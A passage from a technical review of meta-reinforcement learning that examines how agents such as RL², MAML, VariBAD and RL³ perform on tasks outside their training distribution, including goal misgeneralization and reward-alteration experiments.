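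The memory-wipe comparison is also hard to extend to unfamiliar tasks, because the experimenter has to tell the wiped agent which task it faces, and a label for a new task is also an unfamiliar input. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) came closer to separating the agent's belief about the task from how it uses that belief. The agent has a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a short list of numbers describing the task. On a new task, gradient descent adjusts those numbers until the predictions fit what the agent has seen. The policy also takes these numbers as input.

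Mendonca and colleagues point out that the numbers may describe the new task well but be unlike any the policy was trained on, in which case the policy may respond badly. They therefore added a second stage, which takes stored experience from the training tasks, replaces the rewards and outcomes with those the model predicts for the new task, and trains the policy further on the result. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run at target speeds between 0 and 1.5 metres per second and then had to run at 2.5 to 3. The agent did better with the second stage than without it. An agent can therefore have a good description of its task and still not know how to perform it, and the belief account covers only how the agent identifies the task.

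A task can also become unfamiliar when only the meaning of the agent's inputs or outputs changes. If someone rewires a robot so that the signal for its left knee moves its right hip, a learner that starts from scratch is no worse off, but a network with frozen weights has already learned the old wiring. Kirsch and colleagues pointed out that reshuffling inputs and outputs affects typical meta-trained networks. They built an agent that applies the same learned rule to every input and output, so their order makes no difference. It generalised better to observations and actions it had not met in training.

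Mendonca and colleagues ran a related test in which they reversed the effect of the controls on three of the cheetah's six joints. In training, the three were chosen from the first five joints, which gives ten combinations. At test, they were always the sixth joint and two of the others. Fitting the task description was enough to beat MAML and PEARL, a method that infers the task with a learned encoder. On a similar test with an eight-jointed ant, fitting the description did no better than PEARL, and the agent outperformed PEARL only after the second stage retrained its policy.

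### Learning by changing the weights

RL² has no guarantee of learning an unfamiliar task, because its learning procedure is itself a trained network. MAML keeps a fixed, hand-written procedure. In its simplest form, each update is

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R_\tau\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is one attempt at the new task, $R_\tau$ is the total reward it earned and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update makes the actions of an attempt more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Meta-training chooses the starting weights $\theta$, but the update rule works the same whether or not the task resembles the training tasks. If the averages over attempts are accurate and the step is small enough, the update raises expected reward unless the gradient is zero. The rule can therefore make progress on a task to which the agent's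 prior gives zero probability, although it usually needs much more experience than RL² needs on a familiar task.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether this advantage holds in practice. They compared MAML with RL² and with VariBAD, which has a separate network for inferring the task. They ran RL² and VariBAD both with frozen weights and with weights that kept changing on the test task. To compare methods that start from different levels, they used the score

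$$c=\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

$R_{\text{adapted}}$ is the reward that the meta-trained agent earns on the test task after adapting. $R_{\text{untrained}}$ is the reward of the same network with random weights, and $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is its reward after ordinary training on the test task alone. A score of 1 means that the adapted agent does as well as one trained from scratch, 0 means that it does no better than the untrained network, and a negative score means that it does worse than the untrained network.

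In the navigation task, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on the edge. The training goals lie in one quarter of the circle and the test goals in another. The reward is minus the distance to the goal or, in the sparse version, zero except near the goal. In the speed task, speeds from 3 backwards to 3 forwards are divided into six bands, and a cheetah learns to run at speeds in one band and is tested on another. One of the last two tests moves an agent from running at a set speed to running as far as possible in a set direction. The other moves it from the cheetah's body to the ant's, or the reverse.

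| Method | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah speed | Speed to direction | Cheetah and ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², weights updated | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, weights updated | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

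These averages strongly support the theory. Frozen RL² does no better than a random network on three of the five tests and hardly better on the other two, sparse navigation and the change from speed to direction. The same agent regains much of the lost performance when its weights can be updated.

The −0.49 is the most informative number in the table. If the circle has a radius of 1, an agent that stays at the centre loses 1 per step. An agent that walks to the point on the edge opposite the goal loses 2 per step once there, and one that walks to a point on the edge 90° from the goal loses about 1.4. To score worse than a random network, the agent probably has to head for a particular place, most likely where the goals used to be.

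MAML scored zero on sparse navigation because its update rule needs reward to change the weights. Xiong and colleagues found that it explored only a small area in the direction of its training goals. No attempt there earned any reward, so $R_\tau$ was always zero and the weights never changed. The guarantee of improvement holds only if the agent first finds some reward, and its prior can prevent that even when its learning rule is sound.

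The comparison is limited because the frozen agents had only a few attempts, while the others had 2 to 10 million steps. The table does not show that frozen RL² would stall if it also had 2 million steps. The theory allows for such a stall, but this experiment did not test for it. On ordinary navigation, RL² and VariBAD with updated weights usually took longer to reach their best performance than a network trained from scratch, so their earlier training slowed them down.

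Someone must also decide when to start updating the weights. When Xiong and colleagues updated them on familiar tasks as well, performance sometimes dropped. A Bayes-optimal agent can't make this decision from its beliefs alone, because they only represent how likely each training task is relative to the others.

### Giving the agent ordinary value estimates

A frozen network might do better if part of its input came from a learning method that works on any task. *RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) tested this by running ordinary reinforcement learning alongside RL². The ordinary method uses the agent's experience in the current task to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward the agent would get by taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The network receives these estimates and a count of how often it has tried each action, along with its usual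 inputs, and the outer loop trains it to use them. The network's weights are frozen at test, but the estimates continue to improve.

Bandits show why such estimates are useful. Suppose each arm $k$ pays 1 with probability $p_k$ and otherwise pays 0. If the agent has pulled the arm $N_k$ times with an average reward of $Q_k$, its belief about the task is

$$b(M)\;\propto\;p(M)\prod_k p_k^{\,N_kQ_k}\,(1-p_k)^{\,N_k(1-Q_k)}$$

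The belief depends on experience only through the counts and averages, so an agent that has them can forget the order of its pulls and still act Bayes-optimally. In some other problems, such as when rewards are normally distributed with unknown variance, the agent also needs to know how much the observed rewards vary. The averages are also useful regardless of the prior $p(M)$ over tasks, because once the agent has pulled every arm many times, the arm with the highest average is probably the best one.

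On unfamiliar bandits, RL³ earned only slightly more reward than RL². The agents were trained on five-armed bandits like those of Duan and colleagues, then tested on bandits whose reward probabilities came from a bell curve centred on 0.5. Over 500 pulls, RL² earned an average of 430.2 and RL³ 434.9, each with a standard error of 2.8. A version that received only the estimates and counts, without a record of its experience, earned 433.7. All three earned more than the roughly 392 they had earned on familiar bandits, so the out-of-distribution bandits were apparently easier.

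The difference was larger on random Markov decision processes with ten states and five actions, where the unfamiliar tasks had more predictable transitions than the training tasks. With up to 500 steps per lifetime, RL³ and RL² performed similarly, with RL³ slightly ahead on the unfamiliar tasks. With longer lifetimes, RL³ continued to improve while RL² got worse, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Bhatia and colleagues had replaced RL²'s original recurrent network with a transformer, which made it a stronger baseline than the 2016 version.

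They also trained both agents to find a goal on 13-by-13 grids with obstacles, slippery tiles and tiles that end the attempt with a penalty of 100. At test they altered one feature at a time. When the agents could no longer slip sideways on ordinary tiles, both scored higher, and RL³'s gain was 80% larger than RL²'s. With more slippery tiles, both lost roughly the same number of points. RL³ scored well above RL² on every altered grid, but it had already done so on the familiar ones.

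These results suggest that RL² lacks a running estimate of each action's value that has the same meaning in every task. They don't show that this is all it lacks, or that the estimate matters especially for unfamiliar tasks. Much of RL³'s advantage also appears in familiar tasks, where the estimates mean the network doesn't have to process a long history. When the grids became more slippery, the estimates did not reduce the loss.

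The estimates also change what the agent is likely to pursue. The program computes them from observed reward, so an agent that learns to rely on them will choose the actions that lead to the highest observed reward. If an experimenter altered the reward input, RL³ might follow the altered reward more readily than RL² does, though Bhatia and colleagues did not test this.

### Robot arms and recent methods

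Progress since then has come partly from better training and partly from methods that prepare the agent for tasks outside its training set. Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks by Yu and colleagues (2020), illustrates both. According to Alver and Precup, RL² did poorly there even in the simplest mode, which they attributed to test tasks the agent had not trained on. But in that mode the arm's job, such as pushing an object, stays the same and only the target's position changes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, later trained RL² for 100 million steps on reaching and pushing. It succeeded on 95% of new reaching targets and 98% of new pushing targets from the training region, so the early failure was not a permanent limit of the method, at least for these two jobs.

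TAVT's developers then divided the target region into an inner and an outer part, trained agents on one and tested them on the other. The table gives success rates for RL², MAML and TAVT.

| Test | RL² | MAML | TAVT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach, familiar targets | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Reach, trained outside and tested inside | 86% | 56% | 96% |
| Reach, trained inside and tested outside | 73% | 48% | 99% |
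| Push, familiar targets | 98% | 94% | 98% |
| Push, trained outside and tested inside | 79% | 78% | 98% |
| Push, trained inside and tested outside | 38% | 55% | 92% |

RL² does far better here than the ant did. It does fairly well on targets between those it trained on, and worst at pushing objects to targets beyond them. MAML's performance drops more than RL²'s on both reaching tests, even though MAML is guaranteed to improve eventually. Kim and colleagues ran it with its default settings, and the few updates these allow may not be enough for it to catch up.

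TAVT summarises each training task as a list of numbers, $z^i$, and invents new tasks by taking weighted sums of these lists: $z^{\alpha}=\sum_i\alpha_i z^i$. The weights $\alpha_i$ can be negative, so the invented tasks can lie outside the range of the real ones. A second network predicts the rewards and movements that each invented task would produce, and the policy trains on those predictions as well as on real experience. In one test, the agent trained on two walking directions at right angles and then had to walk in three other directions, two of which lay outside the angle between the training directions. TAVT did better than the other methods. This result shows the value of practising on a wider range of tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can learn a task it has had no preparation for.

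The most recent results, from Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, are less encouraging. Their agent, MetaSTAR, learns from fixed datasets that other agents recorded and never acts during training. It infers a task description from a model that predicts what will happen next. In the ant test, the training directions covered three quarters of a circle and the test directions covered the remaining quarter. MetaSTAR's average return fell by nearly four fifths, from 269 on familiar directions to 59 on new ones. The four competing methods did much worse on the new directions, scoring between −40 and roughly 0.

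When a cheetah agent trained on speeds from 0.5 to 2.5 had to run at speeds slightly outside that range, its return fell from −53 to −107. On a task with sparse rewards, where a point agent has to find a goal on a half-circle, the return fell from 36 to 7, and an older method, CORRO, scored 10.

The cheetah's score is roughly what one would expect from an agent that treats each new task as the nearest old one. The cheetah loses reward at each of 200 steps in proportion to its error in speed. If it ran at the nearest speed it had trained on, its speed would be off by an average of 0.25, which would lower its usual score of −53 by 50, to about −103. This is close to the −107 that Qian and colleagues measured.

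The same calculation doesn't match the ant's score. New directions are at most 45 degrees from a familiar one, so an ant that took the nearest familiar direction would keep about 90% of its progress and score around 240, but the ant scored 59. It may have picked a distant direction, repeatedly switched directions or walked badly, and the return doesn't show which.

In both TAVT and MetaSTAR, the policy receives only the current state and the task description, so reward can affect its actions only by changing that description. This design in effect builds in the third explanation, in which observed reward identifies the task. When Qian and colleagues removed the previous reward from MetaSTAR's observations, it did worse on all three tasks they tried, especially when it had to gather its own experience. An experimenter who saw only that drop might wrongly conclude that the agent was pursuing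 the reward it observed.

### Scores and paths

On sparse navigation, MAML, frozen RL² and frozen VariBAD all scored between 0.00 and 0.05, the same as a network with random weights. Xiong and colleagues plotted the paths of a VariBAD agent that had trained on goals to the left and then had to find one on the right. With frozen weights, it followed a fixed path to the left rather than moving at random, and explored nowhere else. Once its weights began to change, it wandered and sometimes reached the right side by chance.

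The frozen agent's behavior resembles goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. However, an agent that sought only reward and was certain that goals are always on the left would also have gone left. The frozen agent received zero reward everywhere it went, so it had no evidence that the goal had moved.

In ordinary navigation, the reward gives the distance to the goal at every step, and three distances measured from points that are not in a line are enough to fix the goal's position. Missing evidence therefore can't explain the negative scores of frozen RL² and VariBAD on this task. Either the networks could not interpret distances to goals outside the trained quarter, or they had learned to head for that quarter and used the reward only for fine adjustments; both would produce the same low return.

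The agent's behavior after it first fails to find reward would help distinguish these possibilities. An agent searching under its old prior should try one point on the left edge, find nothing and move on to the next. An agent with a fixed destination should stay where it is, and one that can learn a new task from reward should eventually leave the left side. The ant experiment provided a little of this evidence only because its reward happened to be a speed, so the learning curves showed the ant slowing down. A success rate is much less informative. RL² pushed the object to 38% of the outer targets, but that figure doesn't show whether the object ended up at the nearest familiar target or somewhere else when it missed.

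## Experiments that change the training tasks

The simulated ant may have walked the wrong way because of assumptions learned from its training tasks (its task prior), or because its network could not do better. One way to tell is to change the training tasks and keep the test the same. If the failure changes too, the task prior is the likely cause.

### Bandits with linked arms

In one such experiment, Wang and colleagues trained agents on each of five families of two-armed bandits and tested them on all five. In one family, each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 was drawn independently. In the other four, the arms were linked, so if one gave a reward with probability $p$, the other did so with probability $1-p$. Easy linked bandits used probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, medium ones 0.25 and 0.75, and hard ones 0.4 and 0.6. The fourth linked family allowed any value of $p$.

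Agents trained on linked arms had lower regret on linked bandits than agents trained on independent arms. Training on any of the linked families increased regret on independent bandits. The tasks that agents did poorly on therefore depended on the tasks they had trained on, as the task-prior explanation predicts.

Wang and colleagues don't rank the two mismatches in their commentary, but the optimal strategies suggest that an agent trained on linked arms and tested on independent ones should lose more reward than one facing the reverse. With linked arms, a reward from one arm is evidence against the other, so the agent needs only a running count, as in the 0.9/0.1 bandit. Suppose an agent with this strategy meets independent arms that give rewards with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. Both arms give rewards more often than not, so the count tends to drift towards whichever arm the agent is pulling.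 If the agent breaks ties at random, it will get stuck on the worse arm in about 23% of long lifetimes, losing an average of 0.2 rewards per pull.

An agent trained on independent arms doesn't use a payout from one arm as evidence about the other, so it wastes some pulls checking when the arms are linked. It can still find the better arm, because its prior covers every pair of payout probabilities, including the linked pairs. A prior learned from linked arms excludes pairs such as 0.8 and 0.6. Training on linked arms and testing on independent ones should therefore reduce reward more than the reverse, at least in long lifetimes.

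One result in the grid doesn't fit this account. Agents trained on hard bandits did relatively poorly on the other linked families, while agents trained on easy or medium bandits roughly matched or slightly outperformed them on hard bandits. The running count is optimal for all four linked families, so a perfectly trained agent should do equally well whichever it trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hard bandits may have been too difficult to solve. If so, the network's poor performance comes from never having learned the right strategy, so it is weak evidence about the network's prior.

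### When the best policy is not to learn

Meta-training can also produce an agent that doesn't learn. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied a bandit with one safe arm that always gives a reward of 0 and one uncertain arm. The uncertain arm's average reward $\mu$ is drawn once per lifetime of $T$ pulls from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Individual rewards vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$.

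Suppose the agent tries the uncertain arm $n$ times and then commits to the arm that looks better. Its expected total reward is

$$V(n)=-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mu\,P(\hat\mu_n>0\mid\mu)\right]$$

where $\hat\mu_n$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after the trial pulls. Each trial costs 1 on average. The second term is what the agent gains over the rest of its life from having found out that the uncertain arm is good. An agent that never tries the arm gets 0, so exploring is worthwhile only if some $n$ makes $V(n)$ positive.

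The trade-off is easiest to see when payouts have no noise, so that one pull reveals $\mu$ exactly. If $\sigma_p$ is 1, the uncertain arm is better than the safe one in about 16% of lifetimes, and knowing $\mu$ raises the average payout of each remaining pull by 0.083. Trying the uncertain arm once therefore increases the expected total payout if the lifetime is at least 14 pulls. If $\sigma_p$ is 0.5, the uncertain arm is better only about 2% of the time, and the lifetime has to be at least 237 pulls. If $\sigma_p$ is 2, four pulls are enough.

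Noisy payouts slow learning and can remove its benefit. With $\sigma_p=1$, a lifetime of 100 pulls and payouts that vary with a standard deviation of 3, no fixed number of trials gains more than it loses on average. The uncertain arm is still better in 16% of lifetimes, but identifying them would take too many pulls.

Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$, and the agents explored roughly as much as the theory predicted. Where learning was the better strategy in theory, the agents tried the uncertain arm and then chose between the two. Elsewhere they always took the safe arm, even in lifetimes when the uncertain arm was better. Agents with longer lifetimes learned over a larger part of the grid.

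Near the boundary between the two regions, the same training could produce either kind of agent. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights on settings where learning was slightly better in theory. Some never tried the uncertain arm, while others explored and learned. The average of these networks would be an agent that explores a little, which may not resemble many of them. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy.

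This complicates Hubinger's proposed test, because an agent with a hard-coded choice may keep making it after an experimenter changes the reward, and so look as if it had internalised a goal. But when the agent has too little time to use information about reward, ignoring that input can be the best way to maximise the outer objective. Before altering the reward, an experimenter should check that the agent responds to ordinary differences in reward between its training tasks.

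Lange and Sprekeler also varied the training lifetime while keeping the test at 100 steps. Their agents moved around a 6-by-6 grid containing three invisible rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the middle one could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of 11. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to the start and could collect rewards again. Agents trained on short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small reward. Those trained on longer ones searched for the middle reward and eventually for the largest. Every agent had time to search during the test, but those trained on short lifetimes didn't, and they earned less. They had learned in training that searching took too long, though an observer might conclude that they preferred the small reward.

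### From recognising tasks to learning them

Training on more tasks can change the kind of learning a network does. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) showed this in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They used image classification, which is simpler than reinforcement learning because the network sees the correct answer after every guess. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. A transformer saw labelled images from one task and had to label the next image. During testing its weights were frozen, so it could learn only from the examples in its context.

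As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer went through three phases:

- **Memorising.** With few tasks, it gave the right answers on training tasks from the start and gained nothing from further examples.
- **Identifying.** With more tasks, it improved as it saw examples, but only on tasks from the training set.
- **Learning.** With at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved on new tasks, including ones made from a different collection of images.

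The middle phase closely matches the explanation that an agent relies on its task prior. Vaniver's distinction between task location and task learning corresponds to the last two phases.

In a more detailed experiment with a small transformer, Kirsch and colleagues trained 32 networks for each number of tasks and found the change from memorising to learning at about 6,000 tasks. Near that threshold, some networks memorised their tasks and others could learn new ones, with almost none in between, and the outcome depended on the starting weights. Above it, every network could learn new tasks. As in Lange and Sprekeler's bandits, a small change in the training tasks could produce a very different agent.

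To see how general the learning was, Kirsch and colleagues trained networks on scrambled MNIST and tested them on other datasets. The table gives accuracy on the 100th image, after 99 examples. Guessing would score about 10%. The gradient-descent column shows an ordinary classifier trained on the same number of examples without meta-training.

| Test images | Transformer | Recurrent network | Gradient descent |
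| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The transformer is less accurate on unfamiliar image collections, but so is gradient descent, which has no prior from MNIST that could cause errors. Most of the decline is therefore probably due to harder images.

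The recurrent network did much worse, and the original RL² agents were also recurrent. Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of a network's memory was a better predictor of its ability to learn than its number of weights. Some of the early failures of RL² on unfamiliar tasks may therefore have come from a memory too small to hold a general learning procedure, although results from image classification alone are not enough to show this.

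The Bayesian theory does not easily explain the shift to general learning. If a network trains on exactly 8,192 tasks, the Bayes-optimal strategy is to work out which of them it faces. A perfect outer loop would produce a network that does this, however many tasks it trained on. General learning seems to appear because a network of limited size can learn a general method more easily than it can store a long list. In Kirsch and colleagues' runs near 6,000 tasks, the networks that generalised had lower training loss than those that did not.

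Later work on supervised learning supports this picture. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in experiments with balls and urns and with linear regression. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two mathematical models of a learner. In both models, more varied training tasks narrowed the gap between performance on training tasks and on new ones. One of them, a "kernel" learner with fixed features, improved on new tasks but became less accurate on the training tasks, as expected if generalising means losing some knowledge of the specific training tasks.

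More tasks can also make training harder. Networks trained on too many tasks with too small a batch stayed on a plateau and learned almost nothing within Kirsch and colleagues' limit of 50,000 training steps. One remedy was to use the same assignment of labels for a fraction of each batch. The plateau then disappeared, and the network memorised that assignment before it learned more generally.

Uneven training had the opposite effect in *Connect the Dots* (2026), which is about training language-model agents by reinforcement learning. Its mathematical analysis uses a bandit with two actions and two contexts. The policy's preference for action 1, in log-odds, is

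$$(w_1z_1-w_2z_2)+(b_1-b_2)$$

The first bracket depends on the context $z$, and the second is the same in every context. The paper proves that if the two contexts are about equally common in training, a standard policy-gradient method converges to a policy that uses the context. If one is much more common, training builds a fixed preference for the action that suits that context, and the policy generalises poorly when the mix of contexts changes.

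Feedback may explain the difference. Kirsch and colleagues' network receives the correct label even when it guesses wrong, so it keeps learning from the rarer tasks. A reinforcement learner receives only the reward for the action it took, so once it favours one action, it seldom learns what reward the other would have given. If this explanation is right, an uneven training set is more harmful to a meta-trained agent than the image experiments suggest.

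### Training on the levels an agent gets wrong

An experimenter who suspects that training left out important cases could add them, but would have to find them first. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that searches for them automatically. In their simplest example, a mouse in a maze has to reach some cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese.

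They call "go to the corner" a proxy goal. They call a maze distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy loses more than $C$ of true reward there. Distinguishing mazes make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes and a larger fraction $\beta$ of the mazes the agent meets later. Total reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1. Since real training is imperfect, they assume only that it finds a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

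Their first theorem is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one policy that training could accept pursues the proxy perfectly and later falls short of the best by more than $\beta C$. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.01, $\beta$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.9, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training could lose more than 0.9 afterwards. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training might still find a better one.

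The alternative is to train against an adversary that picks the mazes where the agent has the most regret. The aim is then

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\,G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ on a distribution of mazes $\Lambda$. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution the adversary could choose, which includes the one it will meet later. An agent that ignores the cheese can't pass, because the adversary will move the cheese.

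Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10% and always tested on distinguishing levels. The first world was the one with the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, which served as the proxy. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense, but distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests.

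In the corner and key worlds, agents trained with ordinary random sampling pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the dish world, the threshold was about 1%. The agents remained competent, and their score on the proxy goal rose as their true reward fell. The mix of training levels changed which goal they appeared to pursue. Missing information can't explain this, since the mouse could see the cheese. The agents also can't have been pursuing observed reward, because they had no memory and their observations did not include reward.

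The adversarial methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. One, robust prioritized level replay, stores the levels with the highest regret and trains on them. Another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of those levels. In the corner world, both methods worked when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. ACCEL worked for every positive value of $\alpha$ in all three worlds if it was given the best possible score for each level.

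Outside such small worlds, the highest possible score is usually unknown. A more practical version of ACCEL instead used the highest score an agent had ever achieved on the level, but it did worse than random sampling in the key world. Distinguishing levels in that world have few chests, so agents seldom got a high score by luck. The method therefore underestimated how much agents could improve on those levels and left them out.

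The adversary must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. When $\alpha$ was zero, ACCEL succeeded if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one and failed if they could not. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is reliable in those rare levels, because the adversary changes only the level.

The method faces a further difficulty with meta-trained agents, which cannot avoid some regret because they have to discover their task. For example, in a bandit whose arms give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the first pull is a guess with an expected regret of 0.4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+g$, where $g$ is the unavoidable regret on the adversary's hardest distribution minus that on the distribution the agent later meets. Suppose even a perfect agent has a regret of 10 on the hardest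 tasks and 2 on some easier ones. An agent with a regret of 10 on both has reached the minimax optimum, so the objective does not reward improvement on the easier tasks. The researchers suggest that a refined objective, which keeps reducing regret on the remaining levels, could fix this.

### Is the test still unfamiliar?

One objection to these methods is that they work by making the test familiar. If training includes mazes with the cheese in many places, a maze with the cheese away from the corner is no longer out-of-distribution. This is largely true of minimax regret. Its guarantee covers only levels the adversary can produce, and when the training set had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded by creating them. The method is useful for finding gaps in training, but its success doesn't show that an agent can learn a task outside its training distribution.

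The objection doesn't apply when the experimenter measures performance inside and outside the training range separately. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 transformers trained on supervised tasks that each correspond to a direction. The experiment varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and, separately, the maximum angle between their directions and a central one from 15 to 180 degrees.

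Networks trained on few tasks did badly both inside and outside the range they were trained on. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow range did well inside it but badly outside, so adding more tasks from that range didn't help them generalize beyond it. Networks trained on many tasks from a wide range did well everywhere. Among networks trained on 2,048 tasks, performance at 175 degrees improved sharply once the training range reached about 120 degrees, though the test was still about 55 degrees outside it. Adding layers didn't change this threshold.

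It is unclear whether reinforcement learners have a similar threshold. Qian and colleagues' simulated ant trained on directions up to 135 degrees either side of a central one and still did far worse on the remaining directions. However, the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) made a similar separation for reinforcement learning. In their grid world, Banyan, an agent has to combine and transform objects to make a goal object. They could separately vary the map's layout, the objects and the recipe's structure (its steps and their order). After training on one set of tasks, the agents moved to 10,000 unseen layouts or sets of objects, or 256 unseen structures.

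More variety along any of the three dimensions reduced the drop in success when the tasks changed. The result for recipe structures is the strongest evidence against the objection, because the agent had to carry out steps in an order it hadn't practised. But the rules for combining objects never changed, so the agent was using familiar knowledge in a new arrangement. In a related world with continuous movement, the drop shrank from about 95 percentage points with one set of objects to about 50 with 1,000 sets, which is still a large loss.

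The agents' weights continued to change after the switch, but the initial drop mostly reflects what they had learned before the switch. Seth and colleagues found that, over a series of ten task sets, too much variety made later learning worse. Agents stopped improving on new tasks while still improving on old ones they no longer practised. Broad training can therefore give an agent a better start on an unfamiliar task but leave its weights less able to adapt to the next one.

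Banyan measures how well skills carry over, but its agents didn't have to discover a hidden reward function. Meta-World's robot-arm tasks come closer to testing whether agents with frozen weights can do so. *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer agent on either 10 or 45 kinds of task, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, and tested it on five other kinds. The agent received no task label and had to infer the task from experience. Its success rate on the unseen tasks was about 35% after training on 10 kinds and about 40% after training on 45.

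The two versions of the benchmark use different test tasks, so the five-point difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Both versions also used 50 million training steps in total, so the agent had less practice on each kind of task when there were 45. It succeeded on more than 80% of attempts at the 10 training tasks but only a little over 60% at the 45. Shala and colleagues say that generalisation to completely different tasks remains limited because their method exploits similarities between tasks. Even 45 kinds of task may be too few to move an agent from identifying tasks to learning them, since Kirsch and colleagues' classifiers needed thousands.

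## Experiments that alter the reward the agent sees

Changing the tasks usually leaves the reward the agent observes equal to the true reward. A few researchers have made the two differ by giving a trained agent false information about its rewards.

### A false prediction error

*Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the brain learns like a meta-trained network. Dopamine slowly changes the connections in the prefrontal cortex, much as the outer loop changes a network's weights. The prefrontal cortex then learns quickly through its activity alone, like the inner loop. The researchers compared this theory with human and animal data in six simulations, and in the sixth they altered the reward information a trained network received.

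The network's input was the reward prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than expected:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

$V_t$ is the prediction, made before the reward $r_t$ arrives, of the total reward still to come, and $V_{t+1}$ is the updated prediction afterwards. Neuroscientists commonly interpret bursts of dopamine as the prediction error. Wang and colleagues suggest that dopamine might both train the prefrontal cortex and carry information about recent rewards to it. In the other five simulations, their networks behaved comparably when given the prediction error instead of the reward.

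The sixth simulation used an agent split into two recurrent networks, a critic and an actor. The critic received the true reward and made the predictions. The actor chose between the arms and received the prediction error in place of the reward.

The task was a two-armed bandit. A safe arm always paid 1, and a risky arm paid 4 with a probability $p$ of either 0.125 or 0.5, fixed for the lifetime. The agent had to pull each arm five times before it got 20 free choices. Wang and colleagues trained it for about 67,000 lifetimes with accurate prediction errors and then froze the weights. They tested it once with no alteration and in three altered conditions:

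- They subtracted 4 from the prediction error whenever the risky arm paid out.
- They subtracted 1 whenever the agent chose the safe arm.
- They added 1 whenever the risky arm paid nothing.

The agent chose the risky arm less often in the first of these conditions and more often in the other two.

Altering a prediction error is almost the same as altering a reward. Over a lifetime of $N$ steps, if the final prediction $V_N$ is zero, the predictions in between cancel out:

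$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\delta_t=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t-V_0$$

The critic makes the prediction $V_0$ before the first choice, so the actor can't influence it. An actor that maximised its prediction errors would therefore also maximise reward in training, and adding 1 to the error would count as much for it as adding 1 to the reward. The table shows the average value of each pull to such an actor.

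| Condition | Safe arm | Risky arm, p = 0.125 | Risky arm, p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No alteration | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 subtracted after risky wins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 subtracted after safe choices | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 added after risky losses | 1 | 1.375 | 2.5 |

The agent's preferences shifted in the direction predicted in the table in all three conditions. This is consistent with the agent pursuing the reward it observes, but at least one of the shifts fits the other explanations equally well.

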